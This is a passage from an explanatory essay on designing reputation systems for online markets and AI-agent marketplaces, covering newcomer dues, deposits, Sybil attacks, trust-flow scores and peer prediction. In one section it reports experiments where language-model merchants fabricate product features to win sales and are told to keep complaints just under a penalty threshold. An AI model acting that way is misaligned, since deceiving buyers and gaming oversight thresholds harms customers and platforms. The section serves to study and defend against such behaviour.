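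A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established members sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the members leave each period, established members need to collect these dues about 58% of the time to deter other cheating. A member who cheats when he isn't collecting dues gains 1, but there is a 90% chance that he will still be around next period to suffer for it as a newcomer. If dues are collected that period, he has a 90% chance of meeting an established member, who leaves him with −1 instead of 1. He has a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer, in which case he gets 1 instead of the 2 he would have collected as an established member. He loses 1.9 on average in such a period, so his expected loss is 0.9 × 0.58 × 1.9, or about 1, which cancels his gain.

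If a share α of the members leaves each period, the average payoff under this arrangement is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. It is 0.95 if a tenth leave each period and 0.89 if a fifth do. Each member loses only about half a unit over their whole membership, so the average loss per period is small in a stable community and larger in one with high turnover.

Friedman and Resnick proved that on a large site where members occasionally make mistakes and fewer than 30% leave each period, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which established members take dues from newcomers. Established members must expect to do better than newcomers, by enough to stop them from cheating and returning as newcomers. Dues are the least wasteful way to create this gap, because established members gain part of what newcomers lose. Charging dues only after a period in which someone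 had cheated on purpose would be better still. But a large site has so many mistakes each period that one more act of cheating hardly changes the total number of mistakes and cheats, so members cannot detect it from that total.

By the same argument, starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than taking value from them, because nobody gains what newcomers lose from the low stakes. But small first orders also let unproven sellers prove themselves, and the model leaves out this benefit.

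Real communities treat newcomers less favourably than established members in various ways. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but post the goods to an established buyer at once. Among people trading cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation sent his cards first and risked getting nothing back. Suspicion can do more damage in a support group. In a case that Friedman and Resnick quote, someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies. The group began checking that members were who they claimed to be. Some existing members stopped posting, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

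### Entry fees and irreplaceable pseudonyms

With an entry fee, newcomers pay these dues in money and can have full cooperation from the start. If the site shares the fees equally among the previous period's members, people on average get back what they paid. This works only if everyone expects to stay for about the same time. Someone who joins for a short visit won't recover the fee, while others may stay after losing interest just to collect their share.

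If the site keeps the entry fee, its effect depends on how much each person values money. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy members who value a unit of money one hundredth as much as poor members do. The fee would have to be at least 100 to outweigh a wealthy member's gain of 1 from cheating. If a tenth of members leave each period, an entire membership is worth only about 10, so the poor stay out. A lower fee would let more of them in, but the wealthy could then cheat and pay again. Deposits have the same problem, although a poor member who can borrow the money pays only the interest.

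In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) rejects fees because they exclude researchers with few resources. His design puts new accounts on probation, so that a fresh identity is worth less than a damaged one, and asks existing members to stake their own reputation when they vouch for a newcomer. He has specified the system and simulated parts of it, but nobody has built it. His probation rule is a good test for any site, because people will replace their damaged accounts if new ones are worth more.

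Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person only one pseudonym for a given site or group of sites. Members may still use ordinary accounts, but others distrust anyone who does, because that person could have committed to one identity and chose not to. In equilibrium, nobody uses an ordinary account. The scheme restores full cooperation in the model, apart from mistakes, and lets rich and poor take part on the same terms.

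The intermediary needs to know who has received a pseudonym, but not which pseudonym. It can use a blind signature, which Friedman and Resnick explain with an envelope. The member writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she takes out and shows to the site. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope.

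Several weaknesses remain:

- If a member uses her pseudonym as soon as she receives it, the intermediary can guess whose it is. She should wait for a random length of time.
- She can borrow other people's real identities to obtain more pseudonyms.
- The intermediary has a monopoly, because competing ones would have to share their lists of applicants. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role, with conditions on price and regular audits.
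- A pseudonym that covers many sites makes people more accountable but lets others connect activities that they wanted to keep apart.

For software agents it is harder to say what "one each" means. *Toward Web 4.0* observes that schemes for giving every person one account don't extend simply to AI agents, since an agent's uniqueness would depend on its model, its operator and its declared capabilities.<br>

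*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that the Ethereum sign-in standards it reviews were not designed for such agents. A site could instead issue the pseudonym to the person or firm that runs the agent, and hold that person or firm responsible for every copy they launch.

### When a better reputation is a bigger temptation

In the running example, the gain from cheating has so far been 20. Suppose buyers trust a seller with an excellent record so much that he can gain 60 by cheating. Losing their trust forever costs him only 54 at d = 0.9, so he cheats even if he can never open another account. A deposit of 6 would make up the difference. If he can regain trust in three periods with a new account, the deposit has to be 45.4.

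*Tempting the Agent* models an agent's reputation as two numbers between 0 and 1. The level F measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples v = √(FM), so an agent with a perfect level but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum volume. F gradually rises with good service, as does M with more business.

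Each period the agent either works honestly or cheats once and starts again from a poor position. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays e for the quality of its work. A cheat takes a share θ of the volume and pays a fixed cost R to re-enter the market. The operator may also demand a deposit of s per unit of volume, which a cheat forfeits. Tying up that money costs an honest agent a per period for each unit of deposit. The agent cheats when

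(θ − s)v − R + d × (value of starting again) > (f − as)v − e + d × (value of continuing).

A better reputation brings the agent more volume, which raises its fees, now and later, but also puts more of other people's money within its reach. These two effects are easiest to compare when reputation changes so slowly that the agent can treat it as fixed. Without a deposit, honest work on one unit of volume is then worth f/(1 − d) in total, and stealing that unit brings θ.

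In the paper's baseline, f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7. At d = 0.9, a unit of volume is worth 0.6 to an honest agent and 0.7 to one that cheats, so the incentive to cheat grows with the agent's reputation. The deterrent is the re-entry cost of 0.05 minus the value of starting again, about 0.005. The agent therefore cheats only when 0.1v exceeds 0.045, which happens above about 45% of the maximum volume. At d = 0.95, a unit of volume is worth 1.2 to an honest agent, so a better reputation gives it more reason to stay honest.

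In the first of these markets, the agents that cheat are the ones with the best records. An operator who watched only small agents there would see no cheating and might conclude that reputation was working.

In the model, a cheat either keeps his account and receives one bad rating, or has to start again with both level and maturity at 0.01. If each new rating has a weight of 10%, the bad rating lowers a perfect level only to 0.9 and leaves his maturity intact. In numerical solutions on a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities, forcing a restart generally left fewer combinations in which cheating was profitable. Resetting an account after proven fraud is therefore a stronger penalty than adding one bad rating to a long record.

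### What deposits cost honest agents

A deposit reduces what a cheat can keep, but it also makes honest work less profitable. Suppose tying up one unit costs 0.03 a period in the baseline with d = 0.9. Holding that unit indefinitely then costs an honest agent 0.3, while forfeiting it costs a cheat 1. Under the model's formula for slowly changing reputations, a deposit of about 8% of volume is enough to deter agents of every size. Above about 14%, a better reputation no longer increases the temptation to cheat.

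Most of the deterrence here still comes from future income. If the agent compared only this period's payoffs, and quality cost nothing, the deposit would have to be about 61% of volume. An agent that is leaving for good doesn't pay for re-entry, so deterring it takes a deposit of about 66%. A deposit that suits established businesses will therefore not stop an agent that has already decided to quit.

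Deposits become less effective when capital is expensive. If a is greater than 1 − d, holding a unit of deposit costs an honest agent more over time than forfeiting it would. A larger deposit can then make agents with a lot of business more tempted to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* shows that, when reputations change slowly, this doesn't make any honest agent cheat as long as a stays below the fee f. Agents with that much business were earning far more from honest work than they could steal, and the larger deposit narrows that gap without closing it. The paper leaves open what happens if the deposit costs more than the fee.

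A larger deposit may lead even agents that never cheat to do worse work. Good work brings in more business later, but that business is worth less to an agent that must lock up more money to handle it. The operator should therefore choose the smallest deposit that deters cheating, and can also pay interest on it.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of autonomous software agents, calculates a deposit of about $324,000 for one class of high-risk task. Tying up that money would cost an honest agent about $89 a day in lost returns, while the computing for a task might cost between 10 cents and a dollar. Only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part. The proposal suggests that small operators pool their money, but pooling also spreads the loss when one of them cheats, so the deposit deters cheating only if the cheat bears most of the loss.

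The deposit should also scale with the agent's current volume, since a sum fixed at registration soon becomes too small for a growing business. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of registries for AI agents under a standard called ERC-8004, similarly recommends that the cost of changing a score grow with the value the score controls.

All these figures come from a model in which ratings contain no errors and customers follow a fixed rule. They show how the parts of the model interact, but an operator can't copy the percentages. The slow-reputation formula closely matched the full solution when each period's rating had a weight of 0.1%, but became less accurate as that weight rose towards 20%.

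### A penalty based on complaints

Seizing a deposit or resetting an account requires evidence, and many sites have only complaints. Some deceived buyers never complain, and some buyers complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. Their sellers are large language models that write product listings and may invent features to win sales. The platform can't check the claims. It sees only D, the share of a merchant's buyers who complain, and after each round it lowers the merchant's score r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

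P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ).

The score also recovers by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1 in every round.

The threshold τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the recovery rate is 25%, and the platform subtracts the full complaint rate from the score. An honest merchant's score would settle at 0.8, or four stars out of five. With τ at 7.5%, it would stay at 1.

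The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with high scores. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Under a flat penalty, the best-rated merchants would therefore lose less for the same lie. With λ = 3.6, the factor is 1 for a merchant with a score of 0 and 4.6 for one with a score of 1. If 12.5% of buyers complain, the first merchant loses 0.05c and the second loses 0.23c.

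The remaining number, c, sets the overall severity. The operator has to choose it by weighing deterrence against harm to honest merchants.

To set τ, the operator looks at complaint rates across all merchants. If honest merchants are common, their rates cluster near the rate of mistaken complaints, so a low percentile of the distribution estimates that rate. The operator then adds a margin, which was half the estimated rate in the simulations. If most merchants lie, this method may count valid complaints as mistaken ones, and the operator has to use a lower percentile.

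Setting λ is harder. The formula is

λ = (chance that a deceived buyer complains about a merchant with score 0) ÷ (the same chance at score 1) − 1.

The platform can't observe either chance, because it doesn't know which buyers were deceived. Yang and colleagues assumed a pattern and derived 3.6 from it. A search over possible settings in their simulator gave similar values of λ and τ, but the simulator contained the same assumption. A real operator would need to buy and inspect a sample of products from merchants with high and low scores.

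Raising λ can't make penalties start sooner for highly rated merchants, because the factor multiplies only the complaints above τ. Suppose 92% of deceived buyers complain about a merchant with score 0 but only 20% about one with score 1, which gives λ = 3.6. With 5% mistaken complaints and τ at 7.5%, the low-rated merchant faces a penalty once it deceives about 3% of its buyers, while the top-rated one can deceive nearly 17% before it loses anything. The operator should therefore audit highly rated merchants or give them a lower τ.

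### Experiments with language-model merchants

Yang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated market built from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the full catalogue entry didn't support it. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash played the merchants.

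Telling the merchants to be honest did little. When instructed to beat their competitors, they still fabricated between 43% and 93% of the features they added, depending on the model and the wording of the honesty instruction. Only a warning about the penalty reduced fabrication much, and only in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When other language models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, each picked the false listing at least 80% of the time.

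Yang and colleagues then compared their rule with others in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. The measure of success combined two harms: the share of buyers whom false claims had led to a different choice, and the share of sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. The new rule did best with all four models. It was also the only penalty that left honest merchants' sales untouched:

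| Rule | Sales that honest merchants kept |
|---|---|
| The new rule | 100% |
| Recent complaints count most | 96% |
| Average over the whole history | 96% |
| Penalty once excess complaints add up to a threshold | 96% |
| Flat penalty with c = 3 | 91% |
| The new rule without τ | 89% |

A penalty can protect buyers by taking sales away from merchants who lie, and it may also persuade those merchants to stop lying. To test whether it changes merchants' behavior, Yang and colleagues included an experimental group in which lying carried no penalty, because the platform kept each merchant's score high whatever the merchant wrote. If merchants in this group had also become more honest, something other than the penalty would have been responsible.

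The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. Fabrication fell only when the experimenters also added a note to the merchant's prompt after its score dropped. The note told the merchant that its score and sales had fallen, that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and that it should reverse the change. A neutral note of similar length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect with or without the penalty.

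The note worked best when it stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. The fabricated share was then lower than for merchants who could lie freely and got the neutral note, by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the others. If the note appeared only after a score drop, merchants went back to lying when their scores recovered. A standing explanation of how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales reduced fabrication less. Merchants who got it often gave the right reasons for removing a claim, but still fabricated about half of what they added.

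Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, since merchants restrained themselves only where lying reduced their sales. But the note included instructions on what to do, even though it made no mention of honesty, and every merchant that received it was also penalized. The experiment therefore can't separate a merchant's response to lost sales from its obedience to the note. A further test could lower some scores at random, send the note and see whether merchants removed true claims as readily as false ones.

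The distinction matters because a platform doesn't write its merchants' prompts. A merchant's owner might add such a note if it raised profits, but the platform can't count on that. The comparison of penalty rules also depends on the note, because every rule was tested on merchants who received it. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may connect a falling score with their own lies without such a note.

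A merchant that understands the rule might try to keep its complaints just below τ. When the experimenters told merchants to do this without giving them the value of τ, the merchants exceeded it, fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost their good scores. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under the new rule, whereas an attacker who stayed exactly at the threshold would mislead 2.3%. That 2.3% rises to 8.8% if only 30% of deceived buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints reach 20%. The rule fails if deceived buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

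The simulation also kept each merchant's identity fixed. In an open market, a merchant whose score falls below a new account's starting score can open a new account, so lowering its score further doesn't punish it. Beyond that point, only the entry fee or the deposit can deter it.

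## Limit what false identities and colluding raters can do

An entry fee or a deposit puts a price on each account, but a seller will still open extra accounts to praise his main one whenever the praise is worth more than the accounts cost. The operator could try to limit each person to one account, or choose a scoring rule that extra accounts can't influence. Raters who are separate people can also collude, and paying them for their reports may give them a new reason to do it.

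### Why a site cannot simply count people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether members of an open network can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with when no central authority vouches for anyone. His model favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even so, the only direct evidence that two accounts belong to different parties is that together they can do something one party couldn't. To test this, a site might require all accounts to reply within a few seconds, to store a large file of random data, or to solve a puzzle that takes a computer a known amount of work.

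Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members. The test has to be easy enough for an old phone, and the attacker can rent a data centre.
- If the site tests accounts at different times, he can have as many as he likes, because the same computer can take each test in turn.
- If a new account needs only q existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets q accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.
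- If members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can multiply himself. With 900 honest members and three vouchers required, he can approach the members three at a time, under a new name each time, and end up with 300 accounts.

Storage is a partial exception to the second limit. The site can keep requesting pieces of the stored file, so the attacker can't reuse that disk space for his next account. A deposit ties up money in the same way, although a rich attacker can still afford more accounts than a poor one.

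Douceur concluded that these tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members run their tests at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest parties. He thought none of these conditions realistic in a large system, which leaves some kind of central authority as the alternative. Designers may rely on such an authority without noticing. For example, a network that identifies computers by their Internet addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can let attackers in.

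### Why a symmetric score can always be copied

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no scoring rule in a large class can deny influence to false accounts that a site can't tell from real ones. In their model, a reputation function takes a graph of who trusts whom, and how much, and returns a score for each account. The function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust, so renaming the accounts doesn't change their scores. Rating counts and averages are symmetric.

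A reputation function resists false identities if no agent can use them to match the score of an account that previously scored higher. The theorem is that no symmetric function resists them, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score.

The proof takes any graph in which some honest user, Alice, has a higher score than the attacker:

1. The attacker opens one false account for every account on the site, including Alice's.
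2. He makes the false accounts rate each other exactly as the originals do. The graph now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them.
3. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern unchanged. Since the function looks only at the pattern, the false Alice must have the same score as the real one.
4. The attacker owns the false Alice, so he has drawn level.

He did this without any ratings from honest users. Copying a site with a million members would take a million accounts, so the theorem doesn't show that the attack is easy. The proof uses a full copy because it has to cover every symmetric rule at once. An attack on a particular rule, such as an average, needs far fewer accounts.

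### Measuring trust from one buyer's position

The proof fails if the score depends on who is asking. A buyer knows which account is her own and whom she trusts, so she can tell a copy of the site from the original.

Suppose the buyer trusts A up to 5, and A trusts the attacker up to 2. If each link is a pipe that can carry that much water, the maximum flow from the buyer to the attacker is the most water that can get through the whole network. Here it is 2, because 5 units can reach A but only 2 can continue to the attacker.

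Now the attacker opens 100 false accounts, and each gives him the top rating of 5. If A's trust of 2 also counts as a rating out of 5, the usual measures change a great deal:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 1 | 101 |
| Average rating | 2.0 | 4.97 |
| Maximum flow from the buyer | 2 | 2 |

The flow stays at 2 because the buyer's trust can reach the false accounts only through the attacker, and it can reach him only through the link from A, which carries 2. Mathematicians call a set of links that separates two points a cut, and the maximum flow between the points always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. To raise his score, the attacker must persuade A or the buyer to trust him more. Persuading A alone cannot raise his score above 5, because the buyer has given A only 5 in trust.

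Cheng and Friedman worked out conditions under which scores based on paths or flows resist false identities. With maximum flow, the attacker can't raise his own score but may be able to lower someone else's. Suppose A also trusts an honest seller up to 1, and the attacker trusts that seller up to 2. The seller's flow is 3, which is higher than the attacker's. If he withdraws his trust, her flow falls to 1, which is lower than his. Scoring each account by its strongest path prevents this, because anyone whose strongest path runs through the attacker already scores no higher than he does. But this score ignores all weaker paths, so ten independent recommendations count for no more than the best of them.

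Another weakness, which matters more in practice, is that the attacker can pass on A's trust to each of his 100 false accounts, so each has a maximum flow of 2 when the buyer checks it. If she risks 2 with each false account and 2 with the attacker, she can lose 202. A limit on each account is therefore not enough unless purchases from different accounts count against the same total.

All these methods put newcomers at a disadvantage. A new seller whom nobody trusts has a flow of zero, and a new buyer who trusts nobody sees zero for every seller. A seller with thousands of satisfied customers also gets zero if none of them has a connection to the buyer. The buyer can't tell that seller from a fraud by the score, so the operator needs to give people some other way to make their first links, such as small trial orders.

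### Anchoring the score to a few trusted accounts

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives each peer one score that is the same for every user, but bases the scores on a few pre-trusted peers. Each peer divides one unit of trust among those that have sent it good files. The scores come from a random walk that starts at a pre-trusted peer. At each step, the walk returns to a random pre-trusted peer with fixed probability a, and otherwise moves to a peer chosen in proportion to the current peer's trust. A peer's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

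Suppose a is 20%, honest peers give 2% of their trust to an attacker's accounts, and those accounts trust only each other. Their combined score is

0.8 × 0.02 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02),

or about 7.4% of the total, however many accounts there are. If the walker went back to a random account instead of a pre-trusted one, an attacker who owned 900 of 1,000 accounts would get 90% of the total even if no honest peer trusted him at all.

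False accounts still help an attacker somewhat. With one account that trusts only honest peers, he would score about 1.6%. If he adds a false account and the two trust only each other, the walker keeps returning to the main account, whose score rises to about 4.1%. Adding a hundred more false accounts would not raise it further.

The scheme relies on choosing the pre-trusted peers well. If the operator picks ten and an attacker controls one of them, the attacker can get 10% of the total score without any trust from honest peers. The founders of a small network may know ten reliable people, but on a large open network, the choice gives a few members a lot of power and shows attackers which accounts are most worth stealing.

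### A guarantee without trusted starting points

Christiano designed a protocol that doesn't require knowing in advance who is honest. In his main example, random pairs of users get chances to do each other favours. When Alice does Bob a favour, she loses 1 and he gains more than 1 on average, but sometimes he gains nothing. If Bob says he got nothing, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did the favour, or he is lying.

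For each pair of users, the protocol keeps a probability that they should deal with each other, starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. The protocol also tracks favours owed in an internal currency. As a user's balance runs down, each further debit counts more heavily against dealing with him, so a user who only takes favours can't do so for long.

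Christiano compares the honest users' earnings with what they would have earned by dealing only with each other from the start. Over T rounds on a site with N users, their total falls short of this by at most a constant times

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3),

where ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one dealing. Four times as many rounds raise the possible shortfall only about 2.5 times, so the loss per round shrinks. The result holds for any group of honest users, even a small minority. Several groups with different tastes can rely on it at once.

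A long-run guarantee may take many rounds to become useful. In the favours example, let α be the honest share of users, ε the average net gain from a favour, and k the number of rounds per user. An average honest user then earns at least αεk minus a constant times ρk^(2/3)/α. Suppose a favour is worth 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, so ε is 1 and ρ is 4. If the constant were 1 and half the users were honest, the guaranteed earnings would become positive after 4,096 rounds per user. If only a tenth were honest, that would take 64 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the protocol may do much better against a real attacker. But Christiano also proved that no protocol can avoid a shortfall on the order of ρ√(NT), because honest users must risk some dealings to find out who is dishonest.

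The result assumes verifiable identities, which prevent people from impersonating others but not from holding many accounts. It limits the damage per account, so an attacker with unlimited free accounts can do unlimited total damage. The protocol also handles only one transaction at a time, relies on a central calculation, and requires honest users to follow it even when they could gain by deviating. It needs either payments between users, transactions in which only one side has anything at stake, or transactions in which both sides expect to gain equally.

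### Payments as evidence of trust

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies flow-based trust to a market where software agents buy services from each other. The agents pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request when making it. The researchers collected records of 66.1 million payments made over 157 days on 16 blockchains (shared public ledgers). The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. Few agents in such markets leave ratings, so the researchers used the payments as evidence of trust.

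To rate a new provider for a particular buyer, they look for other customers who have paid both the new provider and one she already uses. Suppose she has paid $4 to provider P. One other customer has paid $8 to P and $8 to the new provider, and another has paid $1 to each. The researchers' three algorithms give different ratings:

- Maximum flow gives 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the total.
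- The summation rule applies the $4 limit to each shared customer separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies her $4 by the number of shared customers, here two, and lets them draw on the resulting $8 together. This gives 8.

An attacker who pays his own provider loses only the transaction fee, since the money comes back to him. But to create a link to the buyer, he also has to pay someone she already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that if he spends m on such payments, none of the three ratings can exceed m, however many accounts he opens.

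They then tested the rules on 813 buyers, each of whom paid a provider new to them in the 30 days after a cut-off date. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first. They also calculated how much an attacker with unlimited false accounts would have to spend to get his own provider ranked first for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of taking first place |
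|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Amount spent by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Plain maximum flow was hard to manipulate but a poor guide, because it produced ties between providers for 78% of buyers. The amplified rule predicted about as well as counting shared customers but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. When all customers were counted, only the very top of the ranking was expensive to reach by manipulation, and $310 was enough to get into every buyer's top 25.

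The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days, but an attacker does not have to target them all. Taking first place for the biggest spender alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent. A place in every buyer's top 25 would cost $554. The full attack would cost only about $10 a buyer because a payment to a popular provider creates links to many buyers at once.

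The simulated attacker also lacks some options that a real one would have. He owns none of the providers that the buyer already uses. If he did, payments to them would return to him, and creating links would cost him only the fees. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid his provider, which excludes a seller who gives good service until he has enough real customers and then exploits his reputation. The calculation also leaves out an attacker who can use the services he buys while creating his links.

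Even an honest payment shows only that somebody bought a service, not that the service was good. Just over half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the amount paid, raised the amplified rule's success rate to 25.5%. It would also slow an attacker down, since he would have to spread fake repeat purchases over many days. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their cost comparison because they could not put a monetary value on the delay.

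The researchers could check the predictions only on the 813 buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in their data, only 3,656 bought anything in the 30 days after the cut-off. The results therefore provide little evidence about occasional buyers, who have few links and need the most help.

### Limiting the total loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the attacker who passes the same trust on to 100 false accounts by reserving trust while a payment is unsettled. If the buyer in the small graph pays the attacker 2, the protocol reserves 2 of the 5 units on her link to A and both units on A's link to the attacker. She can't pay any of his false accounts until that payment settles, so the most she can lose at once is 2 instead of 202.

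Her report then settles the payment. A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from her to the seller, equal to the amount she paid. A neutral report, or no report by the deadline, only releases the reserved trust. A bad report destroys the reserved trust on every link along the route.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, at any moment, honest users together can lose no more than the total trust on links from honest accounts to the attacker's. To test this, they built a graph of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum payments and marked parts of it as hostile. Adding up to 10,000 false accounts didn't change the possible loss. Under two simpler rules, which raised spending limits in line with good ratings or reported sales, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold. The test confirms that the software follows the proof, but it didn't include an attacker trying to win more trust from honest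 users.

The limit doesn't cover the damage such an attacker can do over time. A new provider can buy 10 units of trust for a non-refundable fee of 10. If he steals 10 and the victim reports it, he only breaks even. But if half his victims fail to report before the deadline, the trust comes back half the time, and he can expect to steal 20 in all. A more patient attacker can serve customers well, gain trust from their good reports and then cheat for a larger sum.

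He can also attack as a buyer. If he pays honest sellers and reports that he is satisfied, he gains links to them, which he can use to buy from others. He can then destroy trust between honest users by falsely reporting that those purchases went badly. The protocol limits this damage by capping the number of links in a route. If the operator sets the cap at ten, each dollar he has paid to honest users can destroy at most $9 of trust. His true cost may be lower because the calculation doesn't deduct refunds. Even without false reports, he can block honest buyers from using the same links by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They also assume that the accounts which supply the first links are honest, much as EigenTrust does.

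The protection also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between connected accounts on the Ethereum graph, and 44 failed because the combined trust along all possible routes was too low. Limits on the length and number of routes stopped at least six more. On larger artificial graphs with many more links, nearly all payments went through. Approving a common payment on Ethereum would cost between 4 and 21 cents, several times the median x402 payment, so at that price the method suits larger purchases.

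### Paying raters to tell the truth

The methods so far limit whose reports count. Another approach is to pay raters in a way that makes honesty their best response. An operator usually can't check whether a report is true, but it can base the payment on how the report compares with someone else's. Economists call this peer prediction.

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of Alice, who hires a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. After good work, she expects another of his customers to be satisfied with a probability of 87%. After bad work, she expects this with a probability of only 39%. The site compares her report with one other customer's and pays nothing if they differ. If both are good it pays $1.54, and if both are bad it pays $2.62. Provided the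 other customer is honest, Alice can expect these payments:

| What Alice saw | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

She earns $1 more by reporting honestly in either case, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium as long as nobody offers her more than $1 to lie. If a rival plumber might offer $5, the site has to multiply all the payments by more than five, which raises the average cost of an honest report from $1.40 to over $7.

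The scheme has other equilibria that pay raters more than the honest average. If all customers agree to always report bad work, every report matches and each earns $2.62. If they agree to always report good work, each earns $1.54. No customer gains by breaking either agreement alone. Jurca and Faltings show that every such scheme with two possible ratings has this weakness if it compares each report with only one other, because it has to reward agreement and lying customers can agree perfectly.

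Their remedy is to compare each report with several others and stop rewarding perfect agreement. Even a good plumber sometimes disappoints a customer, so honest reports usually include some disagreement. The site pays a rater most when all but one of the other reports match the rater's own, and nothing when all of them match. It also pays a tiny amount to a rater who contradicts everyone else, so if customers agree to report the same thing, any one of them gains by breaking the agreement alone.

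This takes at least four raters. By their formula, the site in the plumber example would pay $12.37 for a bad report if exactly two of the other three were bad, and $6.29 for a good report if exactly two of the other three were good. The site would then pay about $1.82 on average for an honest report, compared with $1.40 before. If all the raters make the same report, they earn nothing.

The new payments stop raters from agreeing on one simple rule, but raters can still agree to file different reports. If three raters report bad work and the fourth reports good work, the three earn $12.37 each. The group gets about $37, compared with about $7 for four honest reports. This scheme is easier for one person who owns all four accounts, because separate people would have to decide who files the good report, which earns almost nothing, and perhaps compensate that person.

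Jurca and Faltings also look for payments that deter groups that assign their members different reporting strategies, and groups that include only some of the raters. They note that no payment rule can work if all the raters collude and can share the money, because they will submit whatever combination of reports pays most. Peer prediction therefore needs some honest raters outside the group. Paying for reports also gives people a new reason to open false accounts. The operator can make collusion harder by paying only for reports on real purchases and choosing at random which reports to compare.

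The payments also rely on the operator knowing how often good and bad plumbers satisfy customers, and on each plumber's quality staying the same. If a plumber can work carefully for one customer and neglect the next, Alice may learn little from her own experience about anyone else's, and the payments may no longer favour honesty.

For such sellers, Jurca and Faltings proposed a different scheme in their earlier paper. After each sale, the seller can admit that the service failed and refund the client. If he claims that it went well, the site asks the client. If she complains, one of them is lying, so the site records a bad report against the seller and charges the client a small fine. In one equilibrium, the seller always makes an effort and admits his failures, because a client he cheats will take her business elsewhere.

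In other equilibria, the seller cheats occasionally and the client stays silent to avoid the fine. How often this can happen depends on how good her alternatives are and on what it would cost her to keep complaining until the seller learned that she always reports the truth. The threat to leave matters only if she would otherwise return, so the scheme suits a courier with regular business customers better than an auction site where most buyers never meet the same seller twice.

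## Choose the signals and how to combine them

Even an honest rater can answer only what the site asks. Operators also count things that nobody has to report, such as sales or delivery times. Each of these is a signal, a measured quantity that stands in for something the site can't see. A signal may predict quality well until it starts to affect the score, and badly afterwards. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of the number of books parents own, which predicts how well their child does at school. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

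### A threshold that sellers can pay to cross

Researchers call this problem strategic classification, which means sorting people into accepted and rejected when they can change what the rule measures. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, and the Contestant then decides whether to change his features. The cost of a change depends on both his original features and his new ones. In their units, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to judge him by his original features.

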